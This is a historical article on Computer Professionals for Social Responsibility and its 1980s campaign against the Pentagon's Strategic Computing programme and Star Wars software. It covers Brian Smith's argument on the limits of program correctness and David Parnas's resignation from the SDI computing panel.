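# Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and the Campaign against Strategic Computing and Star Wars Software

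## The two Pentagon programmes and the origin of CPSR

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was an organisation of American computer scientists that campaigned in its first decade against the growing use of computers in nuclear weapons and other military systems. It grew out of a mailing list that researchers at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a corporate laboratory in California, started in 1981. It registered as a non-profit in 1983 and dissolved in 2013.

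CPSR's best-known campaigns concerned two programmes of the US Department of Defense. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), also known as Star Wars, was a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of American computer science, ran Strategic Computing, a programme to develop artificial intelligence and apply it to weapons and command. Both programmes dated from 1983 and depended on software that nobody had yet written.

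### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Since the 1960s the United States had tried to prevent nuclear war by threatening to retaliate, and it kept enough nuclear weapons to do so after a first attack. At the close of a televised speech on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed to move away from that policy. *Time*'s *Reagan for the Defense* called the rest of the speech a "down-to-earth defense" of the military budget. In the official text, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked American scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" by intercepting missiles before they landed. He expected this to take years, probably decades, and promised to keep the nuclear deterrent in the meantime. He also conceded that a shield paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy.

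Two study teams followed. The technical team, whose work is known as the Fletcher Study, concluded that new technologies justified a major research effort and laid out a schedule that would allow a decision on full development in the early 1990s. The Pentagon set up SDI on that basis in January 1984, according to its *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985). The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union forbade the development and testing of space-based defences, so the administration presented SDI strictly as research that would stop short of field-testing a prototype.

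A new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), ran the programme. Its manager, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, reported directly to the Secretary of Defense. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Costs of the Administration's Strategic Defense Initiative 1985-1989* (1984), the administration planned to spend nearly $26 billion over six years. Much of SDI was at first a regrouping of older work. Of the $991 million for fiscal 1984, all but $50 million came from programmes that existed before the speech. For fiscal 1985 the Fletcher Study recommended $2,385 million, the Pentagon asked for $1,777 million, and Congress allowed $1,400 million.

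It was less clear how effective the shield had to be. Reagan's language suggested protection for the whole population, and in March 1984 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger spoke of a "thoroughly reliable and effective defense" against both cruise and ballistic missiles, although SDI was funded only to defend against ballistic missiles. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, however, judged in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that SDI did not appear to aim at protecting the population against a determined Soviet effort to get through. It described a longer process in which both countries would deploy defences and negotiate deep cuts in their missiles until neither could destroy the other's society.

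The Pentagon had a layered defence in mind. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and the planners divided the flight into four phases, each with its own sensors and weapons.

| Phase | What happens | Time available | Main difficulty for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | The rocket engines burn and are easy to see | 150 to 300 seconds | Very little time, and perhaps a great many missiles at once |
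| Post-boost | A carrier vehicle releases warheads and decoys | 10 to 300 seconds | A much fainter target, worth less with every warhead it releases |
| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast above the atmosphere | About 1,500 seconds | Ten to several hundred times as many objects to sort |
| Terminal | Warheads re-enter, and air drag strips away light decoys | 20 to 50 seconds | Each interceptor can protect only a limited area |

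Layered defence was attractive because each layer would further reduce the number of warheads getting through. In the Pentagon's example, three independent layers each let through 10 per cent of the warheads that reach them, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, get through all three. In an attack with 10,000 warheads, ten would land. The percentages can be multiplied this way only if the layers are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make failure in the next more likely.

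Battle-management software had to coordinate the layers of the defence. Satellites would watch possible launch areas continuously. When engines lit, the software had to distinguish each missile's heat from sunlight and the background of the earth, give each booster its own track, and assign the booster to a weapon, whose sensors then had to find the rocket's cool body. After the engines burned out, the software had to follow the carrier vehicle and everything it released, tell warheads from decoys and debris, and pass each track to the next set of interceptors without confusing one object with another. The Pentagon called this "birth-to-death tracking". After each shot, the system also had to judge in near real time whether it had destroyed the target. A massive simultaneous launch might require ten or more kills per second.

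The programmers also could not know in advance what an attack would look like. The Pentagon expected the Soviet Union to respond to a shield, possibly with more warheads and decoys, missiles that were harder to detect or damage, or attacks on the defence itself. It told Congress that the programme ran too far into the future to forecast accurately which of these the Soviets would choose.

### Strategic Computing

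DARPA's planners started from the complaint that the armed forces' existing computer programs were too rigid for war. Their plan, *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, gives the example of a computerised radar in a recent conflict that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same model and worked out a trick. Four aircraft approached together and split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not reprogram the radar. Programmers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software, and have it flown out, which took several days even as a crash effort.

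DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises. Its planners placed most hope in expert systems, then the leading form of applied AI. These are programs built from rules obtained from human specialists. One rule might be that if a radar contact divides into several, the system should open a separate track for each. The program compares its rules with the facts it has, applies (or "fires") those that fit, adds the conclusions to its facts and repeats the process. It can display the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and its makers can alter one rule without rewriting the rest. The slow part was getting specialists to put their knowledge into words and then translating it into a form a computer could use.

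The plan was unusual in that DARPA chose three military applications that were too hard for existing technology and expected them to "pull" research forward in vision, speech, language, computer architecture and chips.

The first application was an autonomous land vehicle for missions such as reconnaissance. It would plan its own route across 50 kilometres of country and drive at up to 60 kilometres an hour, avoiding obstacles not on its map. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would need about 6,500 rules firing at 7,000 a second, while existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second. Vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but the most powerful conventional computers of the day could execute only 30 to 40 million.

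The pilot's associate was meant to assist the crew of a combat aircraft. It would communicate by speech, monitor the aircraft's systems, handle routine tasks and act on its own in ways the pilot had arranged beforehand. If a wing was damaged, for instance, it might reset the controls to the sensitivity that the pilot preferred.

The third application was a battle-management system for the commander of an aircraft-carrier group. It would assemble a picture of the battle from uncertain reports, rank guesses about the enemy's intentions, propose courses of action and simulate their likely results. After the commander chose a course, the system would write and send out the operation plan, compare events with the simulation, and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. DARPA estimated that the system would need about 20,000 rules.

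DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million. It planned to spend $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, but did not fix amounts for later years. Only $6 million of the first year's money was for the military applications. Most of the rest would pay for basic technology and for shared computers, networks and chip-making services. Spending on applications was due to rise in the late 1980s.

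Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, put the military purpose more boldly to the House Armed Services Committee early in 1984. He said the future balance of military power could well depend on applying "superintelligent computers" to the control of advanced weapons, according to a trade-press account that Newman (1984) passed on to an online AI discussion group in *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*.

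### Separate programmes with a common problem

SDI and Strategic Computing were separate programmes with separate budgets. SDIO ran the first and DARPA the second. The Congressional Budget Office put the Pentagon's SDI funds at $1.0 billion in fiscal 1984, $1.4 billion in 1985 and $2.7 billion in 1986, about fifteen to twenty times what DARPA had planned for Strategic Computing in the same years. SDI was an attempt to find out whether one particular defence was possible, while DARPA wanted a general technology that all the armed services and American industry could use.

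People nevertheless often confused the two programmes. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of CPSR's first decade, regard confusion over names and objectives as a government strategy for promoting SDI. The confusion also had more ordinary causes, as the same department had launched two programmes with "Strategic" in their names within about seven months and had promised remarkable things from computers in both.

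Strategic Computing was not part of SDI, but DARPA's planners expected some of its results to be useful there. In their chapter on military needs, they described how hard it was to build machines that could direct themselves in unpredictable conditions, and named defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case. For missile defence, they wrote, "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems", because people could not react fast enough, while the factors bearing on each decision would be highly complex and unpredictable. They added that much of the hardware and software for the carrier group's system would also work for missile defence, given different data.

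### Specifications, tests and proofs

Much of the later dispute was about how anyone can know that a program will do its job. Engineers begin with a specification, a precise statement of which inputs the program may receive and what it must output or do in response to each. Without a specification, they have nothing definite to check the program against.

Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. For any large program, the tests can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. If a program's behaviour depends on sixty independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2^60 combinations, a little over a million million million, and a computer running a million tests a second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all. Testers therefore pick the cases that seem likely or dangerous, which requires some knowledge of how people will use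 the program and what conditions it will face. When they cannot test under the real conditions, as with a nuclear attack, they run the program against a simulation, a second program that imitates those conditions as far as its programmers can foresee them.

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. The proof shows that the program meets its specification for every input the specification allows, which no practical amount of testing can do for a large program. But it cannot show that the specification itself is complete or correct. If the designers of DARPA's radar never wrote down what it should do when a formation splits up, a proof that the program met their specification would not have removed the fault.

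### The founding of CPSR

CPSR is older than either programme. Its founders came together out of concern that computers might help to start a nuclear war, as US-Soviet relations were worsening. In 1981 researchers at PARC set up an internal mailing list on the subject. They soon began meeting regularly with graduate students and researchers from Stanford, people from the computer industry and local activists. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982. Early in 1983 it registered as a non-profit, opened an office in Palo Alto and started a newsletter. Chapters in other cities followed.

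Most of the founders had research careers at the centre of the field, and several had worked on the kinds of system they now criticised. Severo Ornstein, who helped start the mailing list, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air-defence system. The IT History Society records that he was later the principal hardware designer of the Interface Message Processor, the machine that connected computers to DARPA's ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. At PARC, according to the Computer History Museum (2015), he co-led development of the Dorado, then the world's most powerful workstation. Laura Gould, who helped Ornstein build up the organisation, was a PARC researcher who worked on software that let teachers without programming training make their own lessons.

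Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, was a computer scientist and philosopher at PARC whose doctoral research concerned programs that can examine and alter their own workings. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC, studied how people used office machines such as photocopiers, and she co-directed the Palo Alto chapter with John Larson. Terry Winograd taught computer science at Stanford and had become known for SHRDLU, a program that carried out typed English instructions about a world of toy blocks. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington in Seattle, designed programming systems in which the user states a relation, such as two lines being parallel, and the computer maintains it. He also wrote about computer failure and nuclear war.

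The group took much of its form from Physicians for Social Responsibility, which had opposed nuclear war since the 1960s. Finn and DuPont write that it borrowed the network of local chapters and a way of holding a moral position while speaking as a professional. Just as doctors could tell the public what a nuclear explosion does to human bodies, computer scientists could explain what computers can and cannot do. Smith wrote a general statement along these lines, which members debated at length before adopting it. The group also warned in a newspaper advertisement that computer failure or human error could start a nuclear war by accident.

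CPSR's guidelines also made education its main work. As a non-profit, it was not to introduce particular laws or lobby for them, a restriction that was hard to reconcile with its later work in Washington. Members already disagreed over whether their educational work should describe military computing as wrong or as unworkable.

### Research money and dissent

Criticism of this kind could put a computer scientist's funding at risk, because military agencies dominated the funding of computer science and electrical engineering in the United States. A researcher who attacked a Pentagon programme might be attacking the source of a colleague's salary, a student's grant or their own next project. Strategic Computing was likely to increase that dependence. DARPA intended to give universities a large part in its most advanced AI research and, because it saw a shortage of trained people, to encourage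 new courses.

Finn and DuPont found that activism did harm some professionals, though mostly in undramatic ways. Some CPSR members lost professional opportunities, and the organisers of a major computing conference refused the group a booth. In another Silicon Valley group, the Technology and Society Committee, members who worked on defence contracts risked their security clearances. But CPSR's members were mostly well-paid professionals with secure jobs, and they presented their activism as a moral choice. Finn and DuPont think this helped them avoid direct retaliation. Union organisers in the valley's chip factories had far less protection, and companies dismissed them.

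PARC was a comparatively safe place for dissent because Xerox paid for its research. Computer scientists knew they could do advanced work there without pressure to apply for DARPA money. Early CPSR members recalled that managers neither supported nor threatened their activism. Some PARC researchers, however, backed Strategic Computing because they saw a chance to transform their field.

The disagreement soon reached the wider research community. Newman, who posted the account of Cooper's testimony from a Xerox address, added that defenders of DARPA funding had always described military and civilian aims as the same, but the Pentagon was now asking for computers "specifically aimed at critical military applications". An editor replied, in a note inserted in the message, that earlier military research also had military aims and had still proved useful to civilian industry.

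### Chronology, 1981 to 1993

- **1981:** Researchers at PARC start a mailing list on computers and nuclear war.
- **Summer 1982:** The group chooses the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.
- **Early 1983:** CPSR registers as a non-profit and begins its newsletter.
- **23 March 1983:** Reagan calls for a defence against nuclear missiles.
- **28 October 1983:** DARPA completes its plan for Strategic Computing.
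- **January 1984:** The Pentagon establishes SDI as a research programme.
- **1984:** Ornstein, Smith and Suchman criticise Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
- **June 1985:** David Parnas, a software engineer and Navy consultant, resigns from SDIO's computing panel.
- **December 1985:** The panel, by then known as the Eastport Group, issues its report.
- **May 1988:** Congress receives the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that covers missile-defence software and has Parnas on its advisory panel.
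- **1988–89:** CPSR reaches its peak of 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.
- **1990:** The new Electronic Frontier Foundation gives CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties online.
- **1993:** Strategic Computing ends after spending about $1 billion, and the Pentagon renames SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization.

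## CPSR's case against artificial intelligence in weapons

CPSR's main criticism of Strategic Computing appeared about a year after DARPA finished its plan. Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published one version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. Another followed in February 1985 in *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of a large American society of computer scientists. The magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted this second version a few months later.

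The authors conceded a good deal. They had no objection to the new chips and parallel computers that DARPA wanted, or to military projects as such, and they accepted that AI was a new and important technology. They objected to one use of it, which was to let machines make decisions in critical military situations. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations. Outside that range it may do the wrong thing.
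2. War produces situations that nobody anticipated.
3. The limit is fundamental, so a faster machine or a larger set of rules will not remove it.
4. Computers should therefore not make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

DARPA's own planners had written that military situations were becoming less predictable, and the critics quoted them. The two sides disagreed over what machines could do about this unpredictability.

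Ornstein, Smith and Suchman argued this point partly from experience. American warning systems had raised false alarms over a moonrise and a flock of geese, among other things, and people with enough time to think had caught the errors. The three also made a more general argument about common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre. The friend will cope, using knowledge that neither of them thought about beforehand. A programmer who wants a machine to cope in the same way has to write that knowledge down, without knowing which parts will matter and usually without noticing how much of it there is.

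This was a particular problem for expert systems, because their makers built them by asking specialists for rules. A naval officer could explain how to classify a radar contact, but would be unlikely to think of listing all the signs that tell an experienced officer when a rule gives a silly answer. The authors judged that the expert systems of the day lacked even a small child's common sense.

That was a judgement about existing programs, and better programs might overturn it. The *Bulletin* version, as Finn and DuPont quote it, calls the limit "fundamental", but the judgement cannot by itself support that claim. Smith gave a stronger argument for it a few months later in a paper on models.

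Ornstein, Smith and Suchman objected to entrusting devastating decisions to computers because of how warfare had changed. Weapons had become more destructive, commanders planned their use further in advance and from further away, and events moved faster. Two countries now faced each other with forces that could destroy both in less than an hour. The three thought there might be no way to get reliable decisions from either computers or humans in such circumstances, and they feared that DARPA's promises would give politicians and the public a false sense of security.

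They ended with the arms race. They argued that new weapons had created the shortage of time, and that DARPA was now offering more new technology as the cure. In their view, earlier attempts to gain military superiority through technology had produced the present danger, and "intelligent" weapons would be one more technical answer to a political problem. This objection does not depend on the one about reliability, since even a perfectly reliable weapon could push the Soviet Union into building its own. But it is much the weaker part of their case, because they gave it only a few sentences and did not discuss how the Soviet Union was likely to respond.

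They said even less about the direction of research. They noted that DARPA wanted to tie grants to military needs and strict timetables so that researchers would concentrate on military objectives instead of following their own course. The wording suggests disapproval, but they did not argue the point.

### Promises and a Senate hearing

The authors also blamed their own profession. They wrote that researchers who wanted funding had promised too much. In the 1950s, for example, many people had expected fully automatic translation soon, but it still did not exist. When a program fell short of "reasoning" or "understanding", researchers tended to redefine the word to fit what the program did. Colleagues might allow for this, but politicians and officials took the words literally.

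As evidence, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984. When Senator Joseph Biden asked about a president who made a mistake during a missile attack, Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, interrupted to say that "we might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake". The three took the remark to show a belief that computers could take over critical decisions and correct human judgement.

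The remark is weaker evidence than they made it out to be. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes Cooper as privately opposed to SDI but trying to support the administration loyally. He called the senators' question hypothetical and grew irritated as they pressed it. Moreover, the hearing was about missile defence, which Cooper's agency was handing over. Still, CPSR's members concluded that they did not want him in charge of Strategic Computing. They were more comfortable with Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and cared more about the basic technology than about the weapons.

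### Smith's argument about models

Smith presented *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) at a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest in the summer of 1985. The paper begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported a large Soviet attack. Computer scientists had since learned to prove mathematically that some programs were "correct", but Smith wrote that such a proof would not have prevented the false alarm.

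His reasoning starts from how people build programs. Before writing one, they form a model of the part of the world it will deal with, and the program then works only with what is in the model. Some traffic lights, for example, rest on a model of traffic as large pieces of metal, which a detector under the road can sense. Cyclists have trouble with these lights because a bicycle contains too little iron to register. A program that sets drug doses might represent patients by weight, age and sex and ignore everything else.

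Smith considered such omissions necessary rather than careless. A model is useful because it leaves things out, and a designer who tried to include everything would never finish. The omissions become a problem when the program acts, because the drug goes into a real patient, who has all the properties that the model ignored.

There are thus two relationships to worry about, one between the program and the model and the other between the model and the world. A proof of correctness deals only with the first, because it shows that the program meets a specification that the designers wrote in terms of the same model. Smith wrote that there was no theory of the relationship between the model and the world.

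Even the comparison of program and specification gives less assurance than it seems to. Smith's example is a program for factoring numbers, with this specification:

Given a number C, produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C.

A programmer might write a program, prove that it meets the specification, which requires only that A × B = C, and then try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It will always return 1 and C, and the proof is sound because 1 × C = C. The programmer forgot to rule this out. If the specification is changed so that neither A nor B may be 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it, since (−1) × (−14) = 14, and is just as useless. Smith proposed that computer scientists stop calling these results proofs of correctness and speak of "relative consistency", since they establish only that two formal descriptions agree.

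He still thought the proofs were worth having, because constructing one forces programmers to spell out their model, and they often find mistakes in the process.

Anyone can see at once that the factoring answer is wrong, but an error in a warning system is harder to spot. The designers of a simplified system might assume that any large object coming over the horizon is an aircraft, a satellite or a missile. They have a catalogue of satellites and know the greatest height at which aircraft fly, so they specify that the system must report a missile if an object is too high to be an aircraft and is not in the catalogue. Programmers write the software and prove that it follows this rule for every possible radar signal.

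When the moon rises, the radar detects an object that is far too high to be an aircraft and is not in the catalogue, so the system reports a missile, exactly as specified. The proof covered every signal, including this one, and therefore showed that the system would respond to the moon by reporting an attack. A simulation would not have revealed the fault either if the same designers had built the simulated sky, because they would have left the moon out of that too.

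The designers could add the moon to the catalogue afterwards, but Smith used the example of a refrigerator to argue that even careful designers would miss such things. In his example, a buyer wants a contract so exact that anything satisfying it will be acceptable. The buyer specifies an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a volume, a price and a limit on electricity. The supplier could meet these terms with a cold plastic bag, or with a machine that hurls objects across the kitchen when someone opens the door. A good refrigerator, on the other hand, would break the contract if its owner put a working toaster inside. The buyer can fix each of these problems after thinking of it, but can't tell from the contract which problems remain. Ordinary contracts work because people read them with common sense.

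Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later made a similar point about real accidents. In a column quoted on a blog by egdaylight, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. On that account, the programs mostly worked as their designers had specified.

Smith's argument shows that no proof can guarantee safe behaviour in the world, but it does not show how often models fail or how much damage the failures do. He accepted that some subjects suit modelling well, such as warehouse stocks, telephone connections and, up to a point, the paths of aircraft approaching an airport. The objects involved are few and regular. War is harder to model because it involves other people, some of whom are looking for whatever the model leaves out.

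Smith said the argument also applies to people, who reason with partial models too. Armies allow for this by expecting soldiers to use judgement when their orders do not fit the situation, and they may punish a soldier who follows an immoral order. Smith did not think it impossible in principle to build a responsible machine, though he said the AI of 1985 was about as far from that as mosquitoes were from flying to the moon. Even a responsible machine would sometimes be wrong. A person forced to decide within seconds whether to annihilate Europe should therefore worry us for much the same reasons as a computer would. He suggested negotiating treaties that slowed the weapons down.

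This makes the limit fundamental, as CPSR had claimed, but somewhat weakens CPSR's conclusion. If the limit applies to every reasoner, it cannot alone justify a rule against computers. CPSR also needed the claim, easy to defend in the 1980s, that people bring a wider background to an unexpected event and, given time, can use it to notice that something is wrong.

### DARPA's case for adaptive machines

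DARPA's planners had drawn the opposite lesson from unpredictability. Their main example was the radar that lost track of four aircraft that flew in together and then split up, which they saw as an argument against leaving things as they were. American forces already depended on computers to hold off larger armies, so in DARPA's view artificial intelligence had to be compared with the rigid programs those forces were using.

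Giving the work back to people was not much of an alternative, because crews of aircraft, tanks and ships had to make complex decisions in very little time, amid noise, vibration and violent movement, with more information than they could absorb. Current computers were fast enough for modern battle but could not cope with its surprises, and people, who handled surprises better, were too slow. The planners concluded that the forces needed machines that could handle both speed and surprise, which would leave people freer to set objectives and make the important judgements. They also believed that better defences against massed forces would make a major war less likely.

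The radar example supports much of this. The repair took days only because nobody in the field could change the program. With an expert system, someone there might have added a rule for contacts that divide and had the radar working again before the next raid.

DARPA also acknowledged the difficulties. Its planners reported that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules on opening fire might change quickly. The planners required the chosen applications to test the technology at a realistic scale, because systems that worked in the laboratory might behave differently when made larger.

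Still, the radar fits Smith's account well. Its designers had a model of how aircraft fly, and that model did not include the trick. The attackers owned the same radar and had time to look for such a gap. An expert system would probably also have lost track of the four aircraft the first time, unless one of its specialists had thought of a formation that splits up. Its advantage was that people could correct it quickly afterwards.

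DARPA's argument therefore depends heavily on whether there will be a chance to correct mistakes after a battle. An air force can lose four tracks, work out what happened and do better the next day. Adaptable software is an obvious improvement for that kind of fighting, and CPSR gave no reason to oppose it there. Missile defence offers no second raid in which to do better. The planners themselves had called it an extreme case, in which machines would have to do almost everything, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman were right that the plan contained no argument that this would be safe.

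DARPA also hoped, more ambitiously, that machines would handle some surprises correctly the first time. It listed expert systems for "codifying and mechanizing practical knowledge, common sense, and expert knowledge" among the recent advances it wanted to exploit. If common sense could be put into a machine this way, CPSR's case would be much weaker. The critics thought nobody could write common sense down. Strategic Computing would in effect test these incompatible predictions.

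The weak point in CPSR's case was its distinction between acceptable and unacceptable uses, because it never defined a "critical" military situation. A land vehicle that scouts ahead of an army seems acceptable, but DARPA's planners also imagined completely autonomous vehicles flying, sailing or driving on long attack missions. A mistake by one of these could kill many people without coming near a nuclear war, and it is unclear from the published argument whether CPSR considered such vehicles acceptable.

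### Supporters and doubters among researchers

Most computer scientists welcomed the programme. According to Roland and Shiman, established university laboratories, start-up companies and aerospace firms sent in proposals. One participant at a 1985 conference said that Strategic Computing was already a success because "we've got the money". CPSR's opposition even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, because officers liked the idea of the walking war machines that the critics had warned about.

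Mark Stefik, who worked on expert systems at PARC, defended the programme in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 1985, five months after the CPSR article. He judged it ambitious and "basically sound", though perhaps flawed by too tight a schedule and by problems of definition. The programme mattered more to computer science than its share of the defence budget suggested. According to Stefik, DARPA had historically spent only about a tenth of its money on computer science, yet it was the largest single source of funds for the subject in the United States. Finn and DuPont cite Stefik for the view that the programme might change computer science research for generations, as CPSR feared.

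CPSR could have accepted the verdict that the research was sound and still objected to how DARPA wanted to use the results. To answer the CPSR article, a defender of DARPA's plans had to show either that the machines would behave sensibly in unforeseen conditions or that nobody would let them make irreversible decisions, and a better research schedule would do neither.

Some of the doubters were insiders. In December 1984 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on military uses of the new computing. The panel endorsed DARPA's applications and suggested more, but two members, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented in part. Brooks had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Everett had helped build the SAGE air-defence system. Roland and Shiman report that both doubted AI was as ready as the plan implied. Brooks feared that a generation of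 gifted young scientists would waste their time on problems that were not ready to be solved. Everett thought the armed forces needed to understand their problems better more than they needed faster computers.

These men did not oppose automated weapons, but they thought the money could do more for defence elsewhere. Their doubts still lend weight to CPSR's complaint about inflated promises, since neither had any political reason to share it. A year later David Parnas, who also had no objection to military work, wrote that he did not expect AI research to help in building reliable military software (Parnas 1985).

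At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott, who worked on AI at Yale, said that researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years were deeply uneasy because public expectations had risen too high. In the worst case he described, Strategic Computing would collapse within five years as its autonomous vehicles failed to roll. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort to build intelligent computers, would also fail. Start-up companies would go under, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this prospect the "AI winter".

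McDermott worried about the future of AI research, whereas CPSR worried about what might happen while the military still believed the promises. A researcher could easily share McDermott's worry without sharing CPSR's. The remedy for a possible AI winter was to promise less and keep the funding steady, which would have left the weapons applications in place.

### What Strategic Computing delivered

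The programme began with much less AI than its publicity suggested. In fiscal 1984, by Roland and Shiman's figures, it spent $49.1 million, of which 13 per cent went to AI and just under 15 per cent to the military applications. More than half went to microelectronics and shared facilities. DARPA awarded a single contract for expert-system technology. It had so little experience of building such systems that it sent a contractor to ask ten manufacturers how long theirs had taken to build. In 1985 Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, the three people who had planned the programme and won support for it, left DARPA within about six months of one another.

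The applications had been partly a way to win funding for the research. Cooper insisted on them because generals and members of Congress were unlikely to pay for chip design or parallel processing alone. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* likewise places them in a period when Washington expected DARPA to justify its work by showing that it was useful to the armed forces. As a result, the most visible projects were also those for which the technology was least ready.

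The Autonomous Land Vehicle was the clearest case. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built it, and in its first demonstration in 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly walking pace. It went faster on roads over the next two years, but its vision system was very sensitive to shadows and the position of the sun, so software that found the edge of the road one day might lose it on another. In 1987 Hughes researchers got the vehicle across about 600 metres of rough country at about three kilometres an hour, but DARPA had planned for 50 kilometres at up to 60 kilometres an hour. DARPA wound the project down soon afterwards, while researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued working on automated driving with a converted van.

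The Pilot's Associate got as far as demonstrations in simulators. The software could diagnose aircraft faults and suggest what to do about them, but early versions ran too slowly to keep up with a real flight. No air force put the complete system into service. Later research on aids for pilots drew on some of the work.

Battle management came closest to ordinary use. DARPA divided it into separate projects for a fleet headquarters, a carrier group and the army. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, one of the resulting programs tracked which ships were ready for duty and suggested replacements when a ship had to drop out. It was useful to the staff, who had previously done this by hand, but it was much more modest than the battle-planning system DARPA had described in 1983.

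DARPA had also hoped for a generic expert system, with reasoning machinery that could be built once and then loaded with the knowledge of any speciality. Two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, received contracts to work on it. They produced development tools, but no general system that all the military applications could run on. The successful expert systems of the period remained narrow, each built for its own task.

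The planning research did have one notable success in DART, a program for scheduling military transport that helped American planners move troops and equipment to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991. By then, Strategic Computing had largely turned from machine intelligence to parallel computers. *Computer technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Roland and Shiman's history, describes how the programme disappeared into a larger federal effort on supercomputers and networks after about 1990. It also repeats the historians' count of at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme.

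Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, presents the programme as a warning, but according to *Issues in Science and Technology*, it is misleading to call it a failure. Roland and Shiman observe that the judgement depends on what one thought the programme was for. It fell far short of its plan to produce machine intelligence for weapons within ten years, but did much more for parallel computing.

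The shortfall supports CPSR's argument in one respect, since the critics were right that researchers were promising more than they could deliver. DARPA's belief that expert systems could absorb common sense also did badly, at least in its 1983 form. But the reliability argument concerned machines that worked well enough for somebody to put them in charge, and it never depended on the projects missing their targets. A vehicle that cannot cross a field at the planned speed is little evidence about such machines, and its failure might even be reassuring, since no general would use it in battle.

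The trouble with shadows is more relevant. The sun produced conditions different from those in which the designers had developed their software, much as the moon had in Greenland. But this was a fault in particular programs that engineers could correct, and later driving systems coped with shadows far better. CPSR claimed that some further unforeseen condition would always remain, and no single repair can confirm or refute that.

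The successes do not settle the matter either, because CPSR had not objected to programs of that sort. It opposed letting a machine make decisions that nobody could check or reverse, and Strategic Computing never fielded a system that made such decisions. When software proposes a replacement ship or a transport schedule, its users have time to review the answer and reject it, and a bad schedule is seldom a catastrophe.

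## Parnas's argument that SDI software could not be trusted

The software for a missile shield would have to make decisions that nobody could check in time or reverse. In the spring of 1985, SDIO was recruiting scientists to advise it on this software and approached David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in British Columbia. Parnas resigned after attending one meeting, and the essays he submitted with his resignation became the best-known technical argument against SDI.

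### The resignation

In May, Parnas was invited to join the Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which was to identify the computer science problems that had to be solved before the United States could deploy an effective defence. In *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite*, an article for German computer scientists, Parnas (1987) recalled hearing that SDI was a way out of the arms race. He accepted the invitation. Mohr (1985), in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, reported that the panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day. The Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*, reported ten members.

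Parnas spent two weeks writing papers on the problem and concluded that the panel would not solve it. His letter of resignation, dated 28 June, is among the White House papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *CHRON September 1985 (3)* (1985). He addressed it to James Offutt, a naval officer who helped run SDIO's work on battle management, and gave two reasons for resigning: the kind of system SDIO was considering could not reach its stated goals, and SDIO was the wrong organisation to fund and manage the research, so most of the money would be wasted. He wrote that he could not "in good conscience, accept further payment for useless effort".

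He also warned Offutt that unbiased advice would be hard to find. At the panel's first meetings he had seen everyone involved dazzled by the amount of money, and several speakers were visibly delighted by so many unsolved puzzles. Parnas admitted that he liked both money and puzzles himself. This is a reason to discount assurances from experts who hoped for contracts, though it is not evidence about the software.

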